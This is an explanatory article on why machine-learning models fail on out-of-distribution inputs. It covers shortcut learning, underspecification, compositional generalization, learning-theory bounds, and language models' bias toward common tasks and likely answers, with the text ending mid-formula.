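# Why learned models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and what odd questions reveal about them

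## What a training distribution is and when an input falls outside it

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions that a person wrote. Such models translate text, read medical scans, steer cars and answer questions, and they usually do best on inputs that resemble their examples. They can fail badly on inputs that are rare, new or oddly combined, sometimes on tasks that a child would get right. Engineers care about these failures because such inputs keep turning up in practice. Researchers also study them because an odd question can show how a model arrives at its answers, which ordinary questions often do not. Both groups start from a statistical idea, the distribution that the examples came from.

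### How a model learns from examples

A neural network, the type of model behind nearly all current AI systems, contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as repeated correction: the network processes an example, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm changes the weights to improve its performance. This requires a measure of how bad a mistake is. Developers choose a *loss*, a function that scores each output, and the algorithm lowers the average loss over the training examples. For a model f and n examples, each with an input x and a right answer y, that average is

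(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Developers already have the answers to these n examples, but they want a model that does well on future inputs. They use the average over the examples as a stand-in for performance on those inputs because, according to the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, they typically cannot collect the entire population of data.

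A language model is first trained only to predict the next *token* of a text, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 4.6 if it was 1 percent. Developers can train on trillions of tokens because the text already contains the answers and nobody has to label it. This stage is called *pretraining*, and it produces a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that a base model may follow one question with another, because questions often follow questions in its training data.

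Later stages turn the base model into an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning*, next-word training continues on a much smaller set of curated dialogues. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, and the algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check of, for example, a sum or a piece of code. This last stage differs in kind from the others because, as *Controllable AI* (2026) stresses, the model learns from its own outputs rather than from fixed targets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the stages by their targets, which are the token someone actually wrote in pretraining, a curated answer in fine-tuning, and a ranking of candidate answers in training on preferences.

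The *training distribution* is the mix of inputs and answers, with their frequencies, from which the developers drew the training data. Outsiders know it only in outline for most commercial models. The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what went into pretraining. The table compares the cleaned text the institute had available, about 9.3 trillion tokens, with the mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens it used.

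| Type of text | Share of the pool | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic documents (PDF) | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Program code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Papers with mathematical typesetting | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The two columns differ because the developers chose different proportions for the mix. It holds three times as many tokens of code as the pool does, so the model was trained on much of the code more than once, and more than four times as many tokens from web pages about mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues had earlier kept only English documents from the general web crawl, stopped the crawl at 31 December 2024, and removed duplicates, which reduced 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. After that, a paragraph copied across a thousand sites no longer counted a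 thousand times. The frequencies in a training distribution thus depend on both what people write and what developers decide to include. This mix contains nothing about a storm in February 2025, for example, and almost no recipes in Finnish.

### Average error under P and under Q

Call the training distribution P. The *average error under P* is the loss that one should expect from the model on an input and answer drawn at random from P:

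err(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Developers estimate err(f, P), the model's error rate on inputs from P, by counting its mistakes on a test set, a sample from P that the model does not train on. With 10,000 test examples, the estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point. But users may send inputs from another distribution, Q, and then what matters is err(f, Q), which the test set did not measure. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) states that a small test error "certifies future performance on new samples from exactly the same ...", so it does not certify performance on samples from Q.

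Suppose that one kind of input makes up one case in 100,000 under P and that the model gets every such case wrong. These mistakes add a thousandth of a percentage point to the average error, and a test set of 10,000 examples will most likely contain no such case. If the same kind of input makes up half of Q, the model's error under Q is at least 50 percent, even though its test score looked excellent.

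Better training methods cannot close this gap in general. Dive into Deep Learning shows this with an example in which photographs of cats and dogs are distributed identically under P and Q, but every label is reversed under Q, so that what people used to call a cat is now called a dog. A learner that has seen only labelled examples from P and unlabelled photographs from Q cannot tell this case from one in which nothing changed. Any guarantee about performance on Q therefore needs an assumption about how Q relates to P.

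One assumption in classical theory is that the two distributions are close together. Miller and colleagues give the standard result that accuracy under P and accuracy under Q differ by at most the distance between P and Q. A common choice of distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. If the distance is 0.03, accuracy can differ by at most three percentage points. The distance is likely to be near 1 when Q is full of unfamiliar inputs, and the bound then allows almost any difference in accuracy.

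In practice, a model's accuracy on familiar data is often a better guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar data than the theory suggests. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 image models and tested them on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. In many of the comparisons, the two scores were strongly correlated. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy on the original test set accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in accuracy on a rebuilt test set, after the team rescaled both. Models that scored higher on familiar data usually scored higher on unfamiliar data too, but accuracy was still lower on the unfamiliar data.

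For tissue slides, accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on new data. The models had to decide whether a small patch of tissue contained tumour, and the new slides came from a hospital that was not in the training data and had its own staining and imaging methods. Models that were right 95 percent of the time on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance level, to 95 percent on the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when the training labels contain errors and the inputs carry many irrelevant features, models that score better on familiar data can even score worse on unfamiliar data. A test score is fair evidence for ranking models when the data change mildly, but it is poor evidence of how often a model will be right when the change is unknown.

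### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is an input of a kind that the training distribution never or almost never contains. Whoever applies the term has to decide which similarities count, because almost any twenty-word sentence is new as an exact string, while its individual words nearly always appear in the training data. Being OOD is also a matter of degree. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as OOD when its probability falls below a chosen threshold, and applies this definition to each stage of training separately. Its example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. Pretraining may have covered such text while fine-tuning did not, in which case a model that fails has the knowledge but doesn't follow the instruction.

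Inputs can be unfamiliar in several ways. The simplest case is a rare item. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the whole picture, because the training set had none. The rule from input to answer is the same and only the inputs have changed, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. The reverse is *label shift*, in which the answers change in frequency. During an epidemic, each disease still causes the same symptoms, but one diagnosis becomes far more common than in the training records.

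An input can also be a new combination of familiar parts. For example, someone might ask for a polite, rhyming note to a neighbour about a borrowed ladder and an escaped tortoise. Polite notes, rhymes, ladders and tortoises are all common in text, but this combination has probably never occurred. No collection of data can cover every such combination, because a thousand familiar things can be combined five at a time in about 8 trillion ways, more than the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Combinations can be even harder when some of the parts are also unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues describe one such case, in which a clinician asks about a novel drug in a novel group of patients.

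The relation between input and answer can change, so that a familiar-looking input has a different right answer. For example, a program that sorts film reviews into good and bad may have learned to treat "sick" as a complaint before young reviewers start using it as praise. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) discusses this kind of slang under the name *concept drift*, also called *concept shift*. Whether a case counts as this kind of change can depend on what one treats as the input. If a tester changes one word in a well-known riddle so that the answer changes, the full text is new, and strictly speaking the relation has not changed. But a model may respond to the riddle's general look rather than to that word, and for that model the features are the same while the right answer is different. Shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers on the training distribution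 for a reason that does not hold elsewhere, often fail in this way.

Finally, an adversary may build an input to cause an error. Spammers study which messages a filter blocks and write new ones that get past it. These messages may be unfamiliar to the filter, but they do not arrive by chance, so the error has to be measured differently. The measure is the average error under Q for rare items, new combinations and changed relations, but the worst error the attacker can cause for attacks. Finding that worst error requires a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. Zhao warns that a guarantee of robustness may depend on a threat model that natural changes in the data do not supply. Attacks have a large literature of their own, and the subject here is the other three kinds. A tester who writes an odd question also hopes for an error, but usually chooses a question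 that an ordinary person might ask rather than searching for the string of characters that breaks one particular model.

### The long tail

Many kinds of input that are each rare can together be common, a pattern called a *long tail*. Suppose an assistant receives many kinds of request, and 10,000 of those kinds each make up one request in 100,000. Together they make up 10,000 × 1/100,000, or one request in ten. Failing on one of these kinds would lower the model's accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point, but failing on all of them would lower it by ten points.

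The number of these kinds that appear in training depends on the sample size. A random sample of 100,000 requests contains each kind once on average, but by chance it misses about 37 percent of them. A sample of a million contains nearly every kind, typically about ten times each. Real tails also include kinds that occur once in a million requests or once in a billion, so a larger sample picks up rarer kinds but still misses some.

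*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each category in such data as a mixture of subpopulations (birds photographed close up, in foliage, against the sky). The learner does not know in advance how common each one is. The paper's numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, about 17 percent of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation. By the Good-Turing rule, that share also estimates the chance that the next draw will come from a subpopulation missing from the sample. In this example, about one in six new inputs would come from a subpopulation the model had never seen, even though Q and P were the same distribution.

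Web search gives a rough measure of how often people ask something new. Google states that 15 percent of the searches it sees each day are new. John Mueller, who works on search there, had expected people to run out of new things to ask, or language models to push the share up, but he told an audience in New York that it is still around 15 percent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. The share of searches that ask a new kind of question must be smaller, because some are new only in that they misspell a name or ask for last night's football score.

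## Shortcuts that fit the training data and fail elsewhere

A model has to produce some output even for a kind of input it has never seen, and its training data alone do not determine that output. Someone who reads the numbers 2, 4 and 8 may expect 16 next, because each number is twice the one before, or 14, because the gaps grow by two. Both rules fit the first three numbers. A large neural network can represent an enormous number of rules that agree on all its training examples and disagree elsewhere. Training selects one of these rules, and which one depends on the design of the network and the training method as well as on the data.

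### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, 95 percent of the cows stand on grass and 95 percent of the camels stand on sand. The other 5 percent of each have the opposite background. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is right on 95 percent of new photographs from the same source. On photographs where 95 percent of the cows stand on sand and 95 percent of the camels stand on grass, with the rest again reversed, the same rule is right only 5 percent of the time.

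The exceptions in the training data should count against this rule, since a rule based on the animal gets them right too. But 1,000 photographs contain only 50 exceptions, and a large network can memorise those one by one. Its training error then falls to zero, while its accuracy on new photographs stays at 95 percent. The animal may also be hard to recognise. If it is too blurred in one photograph in ten, whatever the background, a rule based only on the animal can do no better than chance in those cases and is right half the time.

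| Rule | Accuracy on similar photographs | Accuracy with the pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the animal | 95% | 95% |
| Read only the background | 95% | 5% |
| Read the animal if it is clear, otherwise the background | 99.5% | 90.5% |

The first and second rules score the same on an ordinary test set. The third scores best, so training that lowers the average error favours it, even though it still depends partly on the background.

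Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could separate the two: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the team changed the positions, so it had learned position as a shortcut instead of shape.

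Training tends to find simple rules first, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. Geirhos and colleagues trace it partly to the algorithm that adjusts the weights and partly to the usual loss for classification. Once a simple rule gets nearly every example right, the loss is low, and training does little to make the network learn anything else. But what counts as simple depends on the network. In the star-and-moon network, each position in the picture had its own weights, which made position easy to use. A *convolutional* network applies the same small filters everywhere, so its design would have ruled out this shortcut.

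### The same training, repeated 50 times

Two training runs can produce models that follow different rules even if the data, network design and method are the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with about the same test score. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random starting values of the weights. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 models were almost equally accurate. Their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated copies.

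The team also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The models' average accuracy was 25.9 percent. Any two models gave different answers on about half of these photographs, compared with a quarter of the ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

The disagreement among the 50 ImageNet models indicates that more than one rule fit the training data, and that the random starting values determined which rule each model learned. If the data had pushed every model towards the same flawed rule, the models should have failed in the same way. That happens in other cases, such as a skin-cancer classifier cited by D'Amour and colleagues, which relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink carried real information about the diagnosis in the training photographs, so the most accurate rule for those photographs had to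 use it, like the third rule for cows and camels.

### What larger and more varied data changed

D'Amour and colleagues repeated their test with BiT, a larger network first trained on far more photographs, and found fewer of these failures. BiT scored 86.2 percent on ImageNet and 52.0 percent on ObjectNet, twice ResNet-50's ObjectNet score. The gap between the two test sets was 34 points, down from 50 for ResNet-50. Accuracy across 30 training runs of BiT still varied five times as much on ObjectNet as on ordinary photographs, so training had not fully determined which rule the network learned. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the larger network, the amount of data or the variety of data.

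Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the effects of the amount and variety of training data in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. They trained a vision model on chosen combinations of concepts and tested it on the rest, where accuracy dropped by 27 to 95 percent. Adding more examples of the same combinations was not enough to fix this, but adding new combinations helped. The cow example suggests why. A million more photographs with the same 95 percent pairing would leave the background as good a cue as before, but photographs of both animals on snow, roads and beaches would make it useless.

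Simplicity bias can also favour the general rule if the training tasks are varied enough. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built artificial tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set, then trained ordinary networks on some of the combinations. The networks handled the withheld combinations better as the number of tasks and the size of the network grew. Sixteen modules taken three at a time make 560 combinations, and 100 modules make 161,700. A network that memorises must store every combination, but the paper proves that the number of neurons needed for the general rule grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The general rule therefore becomes simpler than memorisation as the set of tasks grows. The network still needs suitable data, because it cannot learn a module that never appears in training.

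### A bound on the error under Q

Learning theory can state what a developer would have to know in order to predict the error on new data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for rules that sort inputs into two classes. Let H be the set of rules that a learner can represent. For every rule h in H,

err(h, Q) ≤ err(h, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

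The first term on the right is the ordinary test error.

The second term, d(P, Q), measures the difference between P and Q using only the rules in H. Any two of these rules disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under Q. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½ d(P, Q). It is never larger than the total variation distance, because it ignores differences between P and Q that don't affect how often any two rules in H disagree.

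The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors under P and Q that any single rule in H can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in H does well on both distributions, so training on P alone gives no reason to expect success on Q.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. Under Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement under Q is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than under P. Under P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most err(h, P) + err(h*, P). Adding these terms gives the bound, because the errors of h* under P and Q sum to λ.

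In the cows and camels example, suppose every animal is clearly visible and H contains only the animal rule and the background rule. The animal rule is always right, so λ is 0. The two rules disagree on 5 percent of photographs under P and on 95 percent under Q, where the pairing is reversed, so ½ d(P, Q) is 0.90. For the background rule, the bound is 0.05 + 0.90 + 0 = 0.95, which equals its error under Q. For the animal rule, the bound is 0.90, although it makes no mistakes. The bound has to hold for every rule in H, so it cannot show that a learner has found the animal rule.

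The example with reversed cat and dog labels is the opposite case. Only the labels change, so d(P, Q) is 0. But any rule that classifies a photograph correctly under P misclassifies it under Q, so λ is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

A developer can estimate d(P, Q) from unlabelled inputs, at the price of one more term for sampling error. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, Ben-David and colleagues add

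4 √[(2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

and the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here v is the *VC dimension* of H, the largest number of inputs to which the rules in H can assign labels in every possible way. For v = 10, a million inputs from each distribution and 95 percent confidence, the extra term is about 0.07. For a large neural network, v is so high that the term can easily exceed 1. No amount of unlabelled data reveals λ, because that takes right answers from Q. In practice, the bound is more useful for showing what a prediction depends on than for producing one.

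### Letter puzzles for models trained from scratch

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a question is new to a commercial language model. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own models on data they generated. They tested whether *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, works on problems unlike those in training.

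The data consisted of short strings of letters and two operations. One shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each problem listed two operations to apply in order, and the models had to write the intermediate result and then the answer. Accuracy was 100 percent on the combinations used in training. The table shows the results on new combinations of operations that the models had practised.

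| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Written steps correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift-shift, shift-move, move-shift | Move-move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift-move, move-shift, move-move | Shift-shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift-move only | Move-shift | 0% | 100% |

A shortcut would explain the result in the first row. Every training problem that began with a move continued with a shift, so a model could ignore the second instruction after a move and still get every training problem right. On the new problem, such a model would make the first move correctly and then shift the letters instead of moving them again. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that the models copied the most similar sequence from training. The rare correct answers came from strings such as ANAN, for which both operations give the same result.

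The third row has the opposite pattern. Shifting and moving give the same result in either order, so a model that wrote out the familiar order reached the right answer by the wrong steps. When the team added a third operation for which order matters, models trained on one order scored zero on the other.

Accuracy was also zero on operations that never appeared in training, but this is weaker evidence because nothing in the training data showed what those operations did, so no learner could have worked them out.

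Models also failed when the length or format of a problem changed. Models trained only on strings of four letters got every four-letter problem right and none with two, three, five or six letters. They often added or dropped letters to get back to the familiar length. Inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol in the question also lowered accuracy, especially when the change affected the letters or the operations. Yet the models quickly learned to handle an unseen combination when about 15 of every 100,000 fine-tuning examples were examples of it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The quick recovery also fits a milder reading, that the models had already learned most of what they needed and a few examples ruled out the shortcut.

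### From small models to large ones

The letter puzzles are very different from the work people give large language models. Goedecke argues in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that the first version of the experiment cannot support general conclusions about reasoning. Its model had about 600,000 weights, probably too few for the abilities in question. The puzzles also have a single fixed procedure, whereas reasoning models work in ordinary language and can switch approaches when one runs into a problem. Goedecke adds that people also rely on templates and fail outside their own field, and that the paper did not compare the models with people.

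Zhao and colleagues have since answered part of the objection about size. The current version of their paper covers models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, and reports similar trends in two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, after fine-tuning on the puzzles. But a larger model trained only on letter strings still learns from very narrow data, and the image experiments suggest that variety matters more than amount. The two existing models had already been trained on varied text, but they learned these particular operations from the same narrow examples.

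The training method may also matter. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model first learned individual operations on strings, then practised combining them with reinforcement learning. It could then solve combinations it had not practised, including chains of more than two operations. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect, and neither did practice on problems that required only one operation.

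*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar gain in models of 4 to 30 billion weights. Each of its practice problems joined two questions, and solving the second required the answer to the first. On tests that joined three questions, the 4-billion-weight model scored 40 percent after ordinary practice and 69 percent after practice on joined questions. The 30-billion-weight model's score rose from 58 to 78 percent.

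Reinforcement learning does not always help. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model that had seen only single operations in pretraining scored zero on their combination, and reinforcement learning did not improve it. It did help when pretraining had included a modest share of combinations. Reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that a model already produces occasionally, so it has nothing to strengthen in a model that never produces one. Weak spots can also remain after successful training. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models then solved problems with more numbers and new arrangements, but remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

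### Planning a route on larger maps

In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts text and images, to guide a player across a square grid to a treasure without stepping into a hole. The task had more than one possible route. They trained the model on 1,000 maps from 3×3 to 6×6 squares and tested it on maps of up to 10×10. On some of the larger maps, the treasure was also farther away than on any training map.

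The team kept the training maps the same but varied how it presented them and what steps the model learned to write. Text worked better than images. The table gives average accuracy when the input listed the coordinates of the player, treasure and holes. A* is a standard search algorithm that tracks which squares it has explored.

| Steps the model learned to write | Familiar sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps, distant treasure |
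|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| A description of each choice | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Updated coordinates | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Coordinates and description | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| The steps of A* | 98% | 89% | 74% |
| Coordinates and description, with all shortest routes in training | 93% | 95% | 91% |

The first two rows resemble the results of Zhao and colleagues, with high accuracy on familiar maps and near-total failure when the treasure was far away. The other rows show that this failure could be avoided. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that writing out the current positions after each move helps the model track its progress. It also makes each move a similar small problem whatever the map's size. Showing several correct routes for the same map helped further, perhaps because the model could no longer rely on the quirks of a single route.

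Fine-tuning on small maps could also make a model worse on large ones. A newer 2-billion-weight model from the Qwen3.5 family solved 78 percent of the larger maps with a distant treasure before any training on the task. After the team fine-tuned it to write coordinates and descriptions, it solved 50 percent. Fine-tuning on the steps of A* raised the figure to 83 percent.

Success on larger maps did not extend to more winding routes. Most training maps had a shortest route with few turns, so a model could do well on them by heading towards the treasure and stepping around the occasional hole. That approach fails when the player first has to move away from the treasure. On larger maps where even the shortest route used all four directions, the model that wrote coordinates and descriptions solved 2 percent, and the one that wrote the steps of A* solved 17 percent. After fine-tuning on 1,000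 additional small maps that required all four directions, the A* model solved 55 percent of these larger maps.

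## Why rare tasks and unlikely answers are learned less well

The route planner was trained on few winding routes, and it improved on them after the team added a thousand maps. A language model's training text also contains some tasks far more often than others, and nobody adds examples of most of the rare ones. Models tend to do worse on a rare task than on a common version of it, even when the common version is no easier. They also tend to do worse when the right answer is something people seldom write. Both are forms of *probability sensitivity*, a language model's tendency to do better when the task, input or answer is common in text.

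### Shifting letters by 13 and by 12

One operation in the letter puzzles of Zhao and colleagues was a shift cipher that moved every letter 13 places. A shift cipher can use any number of places. Someone who can decode a shift of 13 can also decode a shift of 12, because the procedure is the same. But a shift of 13, which puzzle forums use to hide hints, is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12.

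McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used such ciphers to test predictions about language models. They based these predictions on the models' main training task, which is predicting the next word. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the team encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English but has little to do with the message.

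A shift of 13 has one advantage besides being common. Since 13 is half of the alphabet's 26 letters, shifting forwards and backwards gives the same result, so a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. But the team found the same pattern in tasks without this symmetry. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

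To test how the likelihood of the answer affects decoding, the team kept the shift at 13 and varied the hidden sentence. They took 100 ordinary sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?". They then replaced some words with unlikely ones and shuffled the order, producing sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences and 13 percent of the shuffled ones.

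Counting tasks show the effect without using nonsense sentences. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but 17 percent of the time when it was 29. They suggest this is because people write the number 30 more often. The table lists GPT-4's results, which are dated but remain the clearest measurements of the effect.

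| Task | What the team varied | Common or likely version | Rare or unlikely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Counting letters | Answer (30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that, under equal conditions, the rare version of a task is harder for a model than the common one. They did not argue that models cannot do the rare version. They used plain prompts and acknowledged that asking for intermediate steps can raise accuracy considerably.

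### How a likely answer wins when only one answer is right

A shift cipher is deterministic, which means that each coded message has exactly one right answer. It may seem odd that the answer's frequency in ordinary text should matter at all. The explanation of McCoy and colleagues uses Bayes' rule. Given an input, a language model looks for the output with the highest probability, and Bayes' rule splits this probability into parts:

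P(output | input) = P(input | output) · P(output) / P(input).

The input is the same for every candidate answer, so P(input) doesn't affect which one ranks first. The best candidate has the largest product P(input | output) · P(output). The factor P(input | output) measures how well the candidate fits the coded message, and P(output) measures how common the candidate is in general text.

If a model had mastered the cipher, P(input | output) would be 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, so the product would be 0 for every wrong answer, however common. But a trained model only approximates these values. If it gives a wrong answer a small positive value instead of 0, and that answer is common enough, its product can exceed the right answer's.

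One of GPT-4's mistakes illustrates this. A test sentence contained the odd name "Annathon", encoded with a shift of 13 as "Naanguba", and GPT-4 decoded it as "Annabeth". Suppose a model scores the fit of "Annathon" at 0.9 and that of "Annabeth" at only 0.002, but "Annabeth" is a thousand times as common in text. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "Annathon" and 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 for "Annabeth". The model therefore writes "Annabeth", although "Annathon" fits the coded name 450 times better. If the model learned the cipher better, it would score the fit of "Annabeth" lower and eventually write "Annathon".

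McCoy and colleagues predict which mistakes a good but imperfect predictor will tend to make by examining the problem it was trained to solve. They do not claim that the model calculates how common a task is or how likely an answer is. A tendency to favor likely answers may also lead a model to invent a plausible answer in place of a rare fact, or to give a famous puzzle's usual solution to an altered version.

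The argument also implies that the input's frequency should matter less than the answer's, because a rare answer is at a disadvantage whenever the model is unsure, while a rare input causes trouble only if the model needs to have learned something about that particular input. The results agree with this. When encoding sentences, GPT-4 did somewhat better on likely ones than on unlikely ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

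### The effect in reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in written steps. Next-word prediction was therefore no longer the only influence on the model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of their tests on it. On the shift cipher, o1 did far better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still fell from 92 percent for the most likely answers to 47 percent for the least likely.

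The team also measured difficulty by the number of tokens in o1's hidden reasoning. In all four tasks where they varied how likely the answer was, o1 tended to use more tokens when the right answer was unlikely.

The effect of task frequency was much weaker. o1 scored about the same on common and rare versions of five tasks, perhaps because the tests had become too easy to reveal a difference. The team then made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift of 12 when the encoded sentences were less likely. In another task, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent, but using the second letters took far more tokens.

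A model that writes out its steps still favors likely text, because it also generates the steps token by token. Another possible cause, suggested by McCoy and colleagues, is that the model in effect chooses among several lines of reasoning and may prefer one that leads to a likely-looking answer.

A later reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini from early 2025, nearly solved the basic cipher task. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested 18 models on seven-letter words with every shift from 1 to 25. With a short instruction to reason step by step, o3-mini scored 98.4 percent at its highest effort setting. GPT-4o scored 79.5 percent, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 44.2 percent. The test used only strings that are common in text, so it doesn't show how o3-mini would handle unlikely answers. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on the common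 shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse on the rest. Shifts of 1 and 3 lack the symmetry of 13, so symmetry cannot explain the whole pattern.

A model may be able to describe a general rule that it applies unreliably. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), all six tested models could describe the Caesar cipher, or shift cipher, and four used a shift of 3 as their example. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared the Caesar cipher with Atbash, a rarer cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. The reasoning model o4-mini handled Atbash much better than GPT-4o, but not as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model without a reasoning mode. The models also struggled with the Bacon cipher, another rare one, but that result is harder to interpret because the cipher turns a message into almost eight times as many tokens.

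Reasoning reduces reliance on plausible content more in some models than in others. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with nested clauses that described plausible or implausible events. On easy questions about highly complex sentences, Claude's reasoning mode raised accuracy by 49 percentage points for implausible sentences and 14 points for plausible ones. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences. A model's overall score can therefore rise whether its dependence on what usually happens increases or decreases.

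### Which features a network has room for

Bayes' rule explains why an unsure model leans towards likely answers, but not why it remains unsure about rare tasks. Even a rare task may appear thousands of times in trillions of training tokens. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) attributes this uncertainty to competition for space inside the network.

They start from a formula that fits the loss of many language models,

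L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants. With unlimited data, the last term disappears but A/N^α remains. If the formula continues to hold, a small model can never reach the loss of a sufficiently larger one, however long it trains. The formula does not identify what the small model fails to learn, so Huang and colleagues analysed a simpler system in which they could calculate it.

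In this system, a network learns several tasks at once and has room for a limited number of *features*, which are quantities it computes from the input and uses in its predictions. Task k makes up a fraction π of the training examples. Each feature of the task has a weight λ, the amount by which the error on that task falls if the network has the feature. Different tasks use different features. Adding a feature therefore lowers the average error over all the training data by

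u = π · λ,

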